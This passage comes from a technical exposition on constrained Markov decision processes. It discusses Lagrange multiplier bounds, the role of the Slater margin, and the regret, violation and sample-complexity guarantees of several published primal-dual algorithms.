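In the two-action example, μ = 0.01 leaves the multiplier at 2. The agent then takes B with probability 0.76 instead of 0.8, and its utility return is 0.38, which is 0.02 below the threshold. Running the algorithm with a threshold of 0.42 would remove the shortfall.

A regulariser by itself is a poor substitute for the cap. Since λ_μ is at most 1/ξ, the remaining violation is at most μ/ξ. Making this shrink like 1/√T requires μ to shrink at the same rate, but then the bound b/μ on the multiplier is of order √T, no better than the bound from the step size. With μ = T^(−1/4), the multiplier stays below T^(1/4) and both errors shrink like T^(−1/4), the same rate as with smaller multiplier steps.

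Published methods use regularisation to make the last iterate converge, and they still cap the multiplier. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, add entropy to the policy's objective and a quadratic term to the multiplier's. The regularised problem has a single saddle point, and their algorithm, RPG-PD, approaches it without the oscillations that make averaging necessary in other methods. RPG-PD still projects the multiplier onto [0, 1/((1−γ)ξ)], so it needs a positive lower bound on the margin. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* also computes its projection region from the Slater policy's margins.

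In that paper, the quadratic term mainly speeds up convergence. When the algorithm solves the inner MDP only approximately, its estimate of the dual function's slope has an error in every round. These errors would add up over the run, but the quadratic term shrinks the multiplier at each step, so the influence of an old error decays geometrically. Finding a single policy whose reward gap and violation are both of order ε takes about 1/ε⁴ policy-gradient evaluations without the term and 1/ε² with it, up to logarithmic factors. The 1/ε² count is for μ of order ε.

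These two figures are for a method with an inner loop that solves each MDP to high accuracy. Taking only one policy step per multiplier step raises the number of evaluations to 1/ε⁵, or to 1/ε^3.5 if the first policy is already close to optimal for the first multiplier. The paper lists RPG-PD at 1/ε⁶. All these rates treat the margin ξ as a constant, so they do not show how much slower the methods become when ξ is small.

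## What can be guaranteed when no policy is strictly feasible?

A feasible finite CMDP has an optimal multiplier even if no policy exceeds the threshold. Without a margin, however, optimal multipliers can be arbitrarily large, and the reward range does not limit even the smallest one. Some algorithms still drive the average violation to zero at the usual 1/√T rate. But no algorithm can use finitely many samples to guarantee a violation-free policy in every such problem.

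### Existence, boundedness and size

Take the two-action example in normalised units and raise the threshold to 0.5, which is exactly the utility of action B. Only the policy that always takes B is feasible, so V* = 0. The dual function is

D(λ) = max(1 − 0.5λ, 0).

The dual function falls to zero at λ = 2 and stays there, so every λ ≥ 2 is optimal. The multiplier has to be large enough to deter the agent from taking A, but no value is too large, because no policy exceeds the threshold.

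Every feasible finite CMDP has an optimal multiplier. The dual function D is the maximum of finitely many lines, one for each deterministic policy. D never falls below the optimal value V*, so the line that is highest for large λ cannot slope downwards, and D reaches its minimum at a finite λ. By linear-programming duality, that minimum equals V*. If the largest margin is zero, the set of optimal multipliers is [λ_min, ∞) for some finite λ_min.

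The argument depends on there being finitely many lines. Adding an entropy bonus with weight α > 0 to the example changes the dual function to

D_α(λ) = α ln(1 + e^{(1 − 0.5λ)/α}).

The only feasible policy is deterministic and has zero entropy, so the optimal value is still 0. D_α approaches 0 as λ grows but never reaches it, so the regularised problem has no optimal multiplier.

Even when λ_min exists, it can be very large. If B has utility c and the threshold is also c, the dual function becomes max(1 − cλ, 0) and λ_min = 1/c, which is 2 for c = 0.5 and 100 for c = 0.01. All these problems have two actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and a margin of zero, so no formula that uses only the number of actions, the reward range and the margin can bound λ_min.

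λ_min can be just as large when the units of utility are fixed, so the effect of a small c is not only a result of the designer choosing large units. If B's utility and the threshold stay at 0.5, A's utility rises to 0.49, and we add an action with neither reward nor utility, then λ_min is again 100, because A misses the threshold by only 0.01.

With exactly known transitions, an algorithm can still find an optimal multiplier. The earlier doubling search should now stop when the policy that solves the MDP for the current λ₀ meets the threshold exactly, because the original version stops only when it finds a strictly feasible policy, and none exists here. When the threshold is met exactly, D(λ₀) equals the policy's reward return, which is at most V*, so λ₀ is optimal. The dual function is flat beyond λ_min, so every maximising policy there passes this test.

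Even a tiny estimation error can invalidate the search. If B's utility is estimated as 0.499, no policy is feasible in the estimated problem. The estimated dual function, max(1 − 0.5λ, −0.001λ), then decreases without bound as λ grows, so it has no minimiser.

### What remains of the convergence proofs

The violation lemma holds for any optimal multiplier, so λ_min can replace λ*. For NPG-PD with exact returns and no cap, this gives a useful guarantee even without a margin. With γ = 0.9, the threshold of 0.5 becomes 5 in discounted units. The published violation bound is infinite at this threshold, but a comparison number of C = 20 still gives a bound of 94/√T, the same as for the lower thresholds.

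But the constant depends on λ_min. For c = 0.01, the best choice of C is about 200, and the bound is about 1,007/√T. Each problem has a guarantee of order 1/√T, but no single constant works for all problems.

A weaker guarantee does cover all feasible problems, and it does not use an optimal multiplier. The reward gap is never below −1/(1−γ), because returns lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Inserting this into the combined bound with comparison number C gives

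violation ≤ (E + 1/(1−γ)) / C + C / (4(1−γ)√T).

With C = 2T^{1/4}, the right-hand side equals

1 / ((1−γ) T^{1/4}) + E / (2T^{1/4}).

Since E shrinks like 1/√T, the first term dominates, so the average violation is of order T^{−1/4} regardless of the size of λ_min. The reward guarantee remains of order 1/√T.

A cap on the multiplier is harder to justify when the margin is zero, because twice the worst-case bound is then infinite and any fixed cap is below λ_min in some problem. In such a problem, the algorithm settles on a policy that violates the constraint.

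The drift argument also fails because no policy exceeds the threshold, so with exact returns an uncapped multiplier never falls. The NPG-PD multiplier still stays bounded in this case, because the earlier bound on λ_t holds for every optimal multiplier λ*, including λ_min. Estimation errors can break this bound. If the estimated utility returns are always 0.001 too low, the multiplier rises by at least 0.001 times the step size every round.

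### Creating a margin by loosening the threshold

If small violations are acceptable, the algorithm can create a margin by loosening the constraint. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, do this with a simulator that returns a random next state for any chosen state and action. They estimate the transition probabilities, lower the constraint threshold by 3ε/8, and solve the estimated CMDP with a primal-dual algorithm. The resulting policy may fall short of the optimal reward by up to ε and violate the constraint by up to ε.

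An optimal policy of the true problem meets the original threshold and so clears the lower one by at least 3ε/8. If the estimate of its utility return is accurate to within 3ε/16, it still has a margin of 3ε/16 in the estimated problem. The worst-case bound then limits the optimal multiplier to

16(1+ω) / (3(1−γ)ε),

where ω is again the size of a random reward bonus. Since ω is at most 1/8 here, the limit is at most 6/((1−γ)ε). The published cap of 6.4/((1−γ)ε) is slightly larger, and it does not depend on the true margin.

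With S states and A actions, the algorithm needs a number of samples of order

SA / ((1−γ)³ε²),

up to logarithmic factors. This matches the lower bound for MDPs without constraints. The large cap does not increase the order of the sample count, because it enters the estimation bounds only through a logarithm. It does increase the computation: the number of rounds is of order 1/((1−γ)⁴ε⁴), so an error ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds. For several constraints, Buckley and colleagues obtain a sample count that is larger by a factor equal to the number of constraints.

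### Online algorithms that do not assume the Slater condition

Over T rounds, an average violation of order T^{−1/4} corresponds to a total violation of order T^{3/4}. *Online Primal-Dual Mirror Descent under Stochastic Constraints* lists this total, with regret of order √T, among the best results then known without the Slater condition. It reduces the total violation to order √T under a weaker assumption than the Slater condition, namely that the optimal multipliers have a common bound. The constant in the violation guarantee still depends on the multipliers' common bound.

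Yu, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, also do not assume strict feasibility. In each round, their algorithm picks a point x_t from a known bounded convex set, then observes a convex loss and a convex constraint cost c_t. The losses may change arbitrarily, while the constraint costs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The algorithm is compared with the best fixed point x* whose expected constraint cost is at most zero.

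The algorithm keeps a running total Q_t, which it updates by

Q_{t+1} = Q_t + c_t(x_t) − R_t.

The multiplier is w_t = κ_t e^{κ_t Q_t}, where κ_t is of order 1/√t. The new element is the regulariser R_t, whose main part is proportional to

[ √(w_1² + … + w_t²) − √(w_1² + … + w_{t−1}²) ] / w_t.

Because the multiplier enlarges the gradients, the regret analysis produces an error proportional to √(w_1² + … + w_T²). An analysis based on the Slater condition uses the downward drift to control such errors. Here the products w_t R_t add up to the same square root, so a suitable constant in R_t cancels the error. The remaining term, the sum of w_t c_t(x*), has a nonpositive expectation because x* is feasible on average. Roughly, what is left is

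expected regret + expected value of e^{κ_T Q_T} ≤ a constant times √T.

This bounds the regret directly. Regret is at least minus a constant times T, so the exponential is at most of order T, and Q_T is at most of order (log T)/κ_T, or √T log T. The total violation is Q_T plus the sum of the regularisers, which Yu, Lee and Lee also bound. They prove expected regret of order √T and expected violation of order √T log T, and similar bounds with high probability. Neither expected bound contains a Slater constant. For strongly convex losses, the regret falls to order log T, but the violation bound does not improve.

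The theorem covers a CMDP only when the transitions are known and the agent sees the full reward and utility functions after each episode. The agent can then choose an occupancy measure as x_t. The theorem does not apply when the transitions are unknown, because the set of valid occupancy measures is then unknown too.

*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) handles unknown transitions with WC-OPS, an algorithm that has no Lagrange multiplier. WC-OPS uses the data so far to build a set of transition models that contains the true one with high probability, and to estimate each constraint optimistically. It then takes one mirror-descent step within the set of occupancy measures that satisfy the optimistic constraints.

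This set contains every truly feasible policy with high probability, even if there is only one. An optimal policy is therefore always available for comparison, and the usual regret analysis applies. To bound the violation, suppose that the estimate of a constraint cost at a state-action pair is accurate to within w. The optimistic estimate is then at most 2w too low. After n visits, w is of order 1/√n, and

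1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N ≤ 2√N,

so these errors add up to order √T. The errors in the transition probabilities contribute the same order.

Both the regret and the violation are of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. This holds even if the violation counts only episodes whose policy misses the threshold, so that later cautious episodes cannot offset them. Stradi and colleagues say that OptCMDP, a 2020 algorithm by Efroni and others that solves an optimistic linear program in each episode, already achieved these orders. In their experiments, the two methods have similar regret, but WC-OPS has much less violation.

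WC-OPS also handles constraints that change arbitrarily between episodes. Its constraint violation is again of order √T, even without a margin, but it guarantees only a fraction ρ/(1+ρ) of the best unconstrained reward. Here ρ is the smallest margin, over all episodes, at any state-action pair that a single safe policy visits. If ρ is zero, WC-OPS gives no useful reward guarantee.

| Result | Setting | Unknown transitions | Reward guarantee | Violation |
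|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, Lee and Lee | Online convex optimisation | No | Regret of order √T | Order √T log T |
| Stradi and colleagues, fixed distribution of constraints | Episodic CMDP | Yes | Regret of order √T | Order √T |
| Vaswani and colleagues | Discounted CMDP with a simulator | Yes | Gap of at most ε | At most ε |

### Zero violation

None of these methods guarantees zero violation when the margin is zero. An example with one state, two actions and a utility threshold of 1/2 shows why. One action has utility 1/2 and the other has utility 1/2 − d, but the agent does not know which is which. The only feasible policy is to always take the better action.

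Telling the two cases apart from noisy observations takes about 1/d² samples. With N samples and d somewhat below 1/√N, the data look almost the same in both cases. A policy that takes the first action with probability p misses the threshold by (1−p)d in one case and by pd in the other, so its average violation over the two cases is d/2. Therefore, every algorithm has an expected violation of order 1/√N in at least one case, even if it ignores the reward.

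Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, prove a general version for learning from a fixed dataset. For every algorithm there is a CMDP with a single constraint in which the expected violation is at least a constant times

√( SC / ((1−γ)³N) ),

or a constant times 1/(1−γ) if that is smaller. C limits how much more often an optimal policy visits a state-action pair than the dataset does.

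The construction for this theorem uses the same idea as one described in detail for a related theorem. Each of many states offers K pairs of actions and one neutral action. The first action in a pair is slightly better or slightly worse than neutral, depending on a hidden sign, and the second is always slightly worse. Constraints prevent the policy from taking the first action more often than the second, so the pair is worth using only if its sign is positive. When the differences are of order 1/√N, the data are not enough to determine all the signs, and every wrong guess reduces the reward or violates a constraint.

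Chen, Zhang and Wen conclude that the Slater condition is necessary for zero violation. Their conclusion applies to guarantees that cover a whole class of problems. In a single problem, such as the example with threshold 0.5, an agent that already knows B is feasible can avoid violation by always taking B. The lower bound is consistent with the online results, since a total violation of order √T gives an average of order 1/√T per episode.

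If the strict-feasibility margin is known, their own algorithm tightens the constraints to avoid violations with high probability. The number of samples it needs grows as 1/(φ²ε²), where φ is the margin in normalised units.

### Lower bounds that grow as the margin shrinks

Some dependence on the margin is unavoidable. Vaswani and colleagues show that with a simulator, any algorithm that reliably returns a feasible policy with a reward gap of at most ε needs, in the worst case, at least a constant times

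SA / ((1−γ)⁵ζ²ε²)

samples, where ζ is the largest margin. Their own algorithm matches this up to logarithmic factors. Compared with the sample count when violations up to ε are acceptable, the extra factor is 1/((1−γ)ζ)², or one over the square of the normalised margin. A normalised margin of 0.1 thus makes the problem 100 times as expensive, and a margin of 0.001 a million times.

In the hardest problems, the multiplier is close to its worst-case bound, so the utility estimates must be accurate to about ε(1−γ)ζ, as the earlier upper bound required.

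Problems with a smaller multiplier can be easier. In the two-action example with a margin of 0.001, λ* is 2. If the acceptable reward loss is 0.1, the agent could raise the threshold by 0.05 without exceeding that loss, but the margin limits the increase to 0.001. With a multiplier near its worst-case value of 1,000, the agent could raise the threshold by only 0.0001, which requires estimates ten times as accurate and about 100 times as many samples.

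*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves a lower bound with the same factor 1/(ε²ζ²) for average rewards. The sum of two quantities that describe the structure of the MDP replaces the powers of 1/(1−γ).

Estimating the margin first does not avoid the difficulty. Vaswani and colleagues can determine the margin ζ to within a factor of 2 with on the order of SA/((1−γ)³ζ²) additional samples. The online method in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) collects data until the total observed slack clearly exceeds random fluctuations, and its bound on the number of episodes grows as the inverse fourth power of the margin. Both counts go to infinity as the margin goes to zero. No finite amount of data can distinguish a margin of zero from a sufficiently small positive one, so an algorithm that must first estimate the margin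 may never finish that step.
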